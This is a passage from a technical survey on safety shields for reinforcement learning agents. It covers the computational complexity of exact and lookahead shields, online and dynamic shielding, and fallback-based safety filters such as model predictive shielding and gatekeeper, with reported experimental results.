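Leaving out a variable is exact if the variable affects neither which states are unsafe nor how the other variables change. The dots in PAC-MAN and the position of the cart meet this condition. Using one shield for several identical cars is also exact, because computing a shield for each car would give the same shield every time.

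Grids, borders between blocks and separate shields for each agent preserve safety, but they may block useful actions unnecessarily or leave no shield at all, as the coarse grid for the cart did. If synthesis fails after such a reduction, a finer grid or a different division may still work.

Short horizons, sampling and learned models weaken the guarantee. For example, if the risk of an accident is 1% in every ten steps, it is about 26% over 300 steps. Treating the ghosts separately can make even the ten-step figure too low. Designers can see the effect of a stricter shield during training, when the agent makes less progress, but they may not notice a weaker guarantee until an accident happens.

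## Can the cost be moved between design time and run time?

A shield computed in advance covers every state of its model, although the agent may visit only a small fraction of them. A shield could instead compute the permitted actions in a state only when the agent reaches it. For an exact shield, this saves little computation in the worst case, because finding the permitted actions in a single state can be as hard as solving the whole game.

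### One query can decide the game

Any succinct safety game can be given an extra first round that leads to the original starting state whatever the players do. In that round, an exact shield permits every action if the controller wins the original game and no action otherwise. Checking whether the shield permits any action therefore decides who wins the original game, which is an EXPTIME-complete problem. Without precomputation, every program that answers such queries correctly needs exponential time on infinitely many games.

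Finding just one safe action is no easier, even if the designer knows that one exists. Let M be an alternating Turing machine with polynomial memory. One version of the reduction from such machines gives a game that the controller wins exactly when M accepts, and the other gives a game that it wins exactly when M does not. Suppose the controller chooses in the first round which game to play. Exactly one choice is safe, so a post-shield that picks it also decides whether M accepts.

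### Can a small circuit store a large shield?

Precomputation could still be useful if the result were small. A table for 100 latches has 2^100 rows, but a circuit or decision tree for the same shield may be far smaller. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes a shield on a grid and then compresses it into a decision tree, because fine grids take too much memory.

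Counting arguments show that most sets of states have no short description. They cannot show that such compression must sometimes fail, because the circuit that defines a succinct game is also a short description of its winning region. There may still be no short description that a program can evaluate quickly.

Suppose every winnable succinct game had a winning controller that was a polynomial-size circuit. An algorithm could then try all circuits of that size, one after another. Connecting a candidate to the game leaves a system in which only the environment has choices, and checking that this system never becomes unsafe takes polynomial memory, which the algorithm can reuse for the next candidate. Deciding who wins would therefore be in PSPACE. Since the problem is EXPTIME-complete, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME.

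*Synthesis of Succinct Systems* proves this and its converse for specifications in the logic CTL and for a type of safety automaton. If PSPACE equals EXPTIME, a controller can use polynomial memory to compute which of its moves are safe at each step. Its program is small, but each step may take exponential time.

Small circuits for winning regions would have a stronger consequence, which involves the class P/poly. A problem is in P/poly if polynomial-size circuits can solve it, with one circuit for each input length. Equivalently, a polynomial-time program can solve it given a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input length. The advice may take any amount of time to compute, so it represents unlimited precomputation. P/poly contains some undecidable problems, and the time hierarchy theorem does not rule out that it contains all of EXPTIME.

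Let M decide an EXPTIME-complete problem. For each input length n, a single game can simulate M on all 2^n inputs, because the latches store the input x as part of the game's state. M accepts x exactly when the state with x on the tape is in the winning region, so one circuit for this region would solve the problem for every input of length n. If every winning region had a polynomial-size circuit, EXPTIME would lie in P/poly.

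Small circuits as controllers would have the same consequence, because they also answer quickly. The environment could first write x on the tape, and the controller would have to choose between the two games built from M.

*Synthesis of Succinct Systems* cites a result from Karp and Lipton's work that EXPTIME can be in P/poly only if it is also in the polynomial hierarchy, which is inside PSPACE. Most researchers expect EXPTIME to be neither in P/poly nor equal to PSPACE, but nobody has ruled out either possibility. It therefore remains possible that every shield fits in a small, fast circuit, which would avoid exponential storage. Designing the shield would still take exponential time in the worst case, because an algorithm that always found the circuit in polynomial time would also decide who wins.

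*Synthesis of Succinct Systems* also concludes that practical specifications may well have small controllers. It reasons that a family of specifications that provably needed large controllers would separate PSPACE from EXPTIME, so such families must be hard to find. That is weak evidence about practical specifications, because a family can need large controllers without anyone being able to prove it.

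Similar results hold for probabilistic models. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) shows that some MDPs described by state variables have policies with no polynomial-size representation, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Under a similar assumption, *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) shows that some approximately optimal policies for POMDPs have no description of even quasipolynomial length. This extends a 1987 result on optimal policies.

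### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

A shield can do less work per query if it only checks whether the controller can stay safe for the next k steps. If k is polynomial in the size of the circuit, a recursive search can do this check in polynomial memory, as it can in games with a limited number of rounds.

The problem is also PSPACE-hard, by a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas such as

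∀u₁ ∃c₁ ∀u₂ ∃c₂ … ∀uₙ ∃cₙ φ.

In round i the environment sets uᵢ, the controller then sets cᵢ, and the latches store both. After round n the error latch turns on if φ is false. The controller can stay safe for n + 1 rounds exactly when the quantified formula is true. Checking safety for k steps is therefore PSPACE-complete, and unlike the exact query it has no proved exponential lower bound.

The weaker check can let the agent enter a state from which it can't avoid harm. Suppose a robot stands at the entrance to a one-way corridor of 12 cells that ends in a stairwell, and it has to move forward at every step once it is inside. A shield that looks 10 steps ahead lets it enter, because after 10 steps it will only have reached the tenth cell. The check first fails in the third cell, where the fall is exactly 10 steps away and no action can prevent it.

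A 13-step lookahead would be enough for this corridor but not for a longer one. A small circuit with a 30-bit counter can describe a corridor of a billion cells, so no polynomial lookahead is enough for every game.

### Shields that compute while the agent runs

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a limited lookahead to avoid computing a shield for the whole model. The paper tests this on a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake must not run into itself or its opponent. The agent chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield can examine the next crossing while the snake is still travelling towards it. The shield models what both snakes could do up to a chosen horizon, computes the lowest achievable risk of a collision for each direction, and blocks directions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

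Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 such computations for each horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, even the slowest took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the horizon. It hardly changed when the snakes grew from 10 to 15 cells, although this greatly increases the number of possible states. The offline shield for PAC-MAN took hours to compute with a horizon of ten steps.

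With a horizon of 15, the agent never lost a game to a collision during training. An agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54. The method has no general guarantee beyond the horizon. It also has no fixed limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if it reaches a crossing before the result is ready.

The computation also has to continue after training. In a harder version of the game, an agent trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield and 698 without it. An agent trained and run without a shield won 870. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that agents trained with shields also need them in operation, since they may never learn which actions are dangerous. By contrast, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an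 optimal policy. The paper's shield maps each set of possible states output by a perception system to a set of actions. With 20 possible states there are about a million such sets, so it helps to compute the shield only for those that occur.

### Dividing the work

Some of the computation can happen in advance even if part of the specification is known only at run time. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. If each of 100 cells around it may contain an obstacle, there are 2^100 possible arrangements, too many to compute a shield for each. Their program computes one shield per cell in advance. When the robot detects obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. Some states may then have no permitted action, so the program also blocks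 actions that might lead to them, and repeats this step until there are no more actions to block.

The last step runs the attractor algorithm again, but on a game from which the earlier shields have removed many moves. The preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. This was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step.

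Corsi and colleagues also avoid the trap at the end of the horizon. Their program treats everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle, so it permits an action only if the robot can stay safe forever within the area it can see. If the robot moves and the new view leaves no safe action, the program keeps using the previous shield, which still works as long as the obstacles do not move. Because unseen areas count as obstacles, the robot may avoid some that are free.

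If the designer allows some risk, a run-time shield is also limited because it observes only one of the paths the system could have taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives an example in which the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and one that causes an accident, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one state meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 100%. When the agent reaches the first state, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. No shield can therefore permit every acceptable policy and still enforce the limit.

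The paper's online shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds actions the agent tried to take, as long as the worst combination of permitted actions stays within the limit. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee, because it could permit the dangerous action in whichever of the two states the agent happened to reach. The shield answers queries quickly, but it needs the lowest achievable risk for every state of the model, which has to be computed beforehand.

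### Relying on one verified fallback

Control engineers often avoid computing the winning region. They design a single fallback controller, such as one that brakes until the car stops, and the system checks before each action that the fallback could still take over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes several versions of this idea. A Simplex architecture switches from an advanced controller to a verified backup when necessary. A predictive safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that still leaves a workable backup plan.

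*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced a version for learned policies. The designer supplies the fallback and a set S₀ of states, such as standing still at the side of the road, from which the fallback keeps the system safe forever. At each step, a program simulates the agent's proposed action followed by k steps of the fallback. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in S₀, the agent may act. Otherwise the fallback takes over. As *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, safety follows by induction, because the system never leaves the states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

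This is much easier than solving a game, because the controller's future choices are fixed. The program only has to consider the environment's choices, and if the model is deterministic, a single simulation is enough. The table compares the possible queries for a game described by a circuit, with k polynomial in its size:

| Query before each action | Complexity | What a "yes" guarantees |
|---|---|---|
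| Can the controller stay safe forever? | EXPTIME-complete | Safety forever |
| Can it stay safe for k steps? | PSPACE-complete | Safety for k steps |
| Does the fallback reach S₀ safely within k steps, whatever the environment does? | coNP-complete | Safety forever |
| The same, in a deterministic model | In P | Safety forever |

The last two queries reject some safe actions. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the fallback only brakes, the car has to start braking 40 metres before an obstacle, whereas an exact shield would let it continue if the next lane is free and it could still change lanes later.

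A better fallback reduces this loss. If the fallback could win from every winning state, and the program checked it over enough steps, the filter would permit the same actions as an exact shield. But such a fallback is a winning controller for the entire game, so designing it is as hard as solving the game, and a small one may not exist.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that use the same fallback differently. Model predictive shielding checks whether the fallback could take over after one step. A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) adjusts the agent's command as little as possible to keep the fallback usable. The third method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the agent could continue before the fallback has to take over. If both use the same model and fallback, gatekeeper intervenes only in states where model predictive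 shielding would too.

In one simulation, a robot has to pass through a narrow hallway while an obstacle twice as fast as the robot repeatedly sweeps through it. The fallback drives the robot into a side pocket. In another, a car follows its lane on a motorway, and the fallback moves it to an empty lane.

| Method | Agent in control, hallway | Robot reached the goal | Agent in control, motorway | Computing time per step, hallway |
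|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 ms (1.3 ms in parallel) |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket, but with gatekeeper it waited there once and then drove on, because the program found that the robot could take refuge later. The results are averages over only five runs per scenario, and gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if it searches only a short time ahead.

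*Policy Library CBF* (2026) reduces unnecessary interventions by simulating several fallbacks in parallel, along with the agent's own policy. If the agent's plan meets the safety constraints, the filter can leave the agent's command unchanged even when every fallback would be too cautious. In that case, the guarantee covers only a finite horizon.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses lookahead to improve performance instead. The program simulates how the shield would affect the agent over the next few steps and picks a safe action that still leads towards the goal. In the paper's grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best path. Safety depends entirely on a separate safety controller, which the designer has to supply, so a lookahead that is too short can reduce the agent's reward but cannot cause an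 accident.
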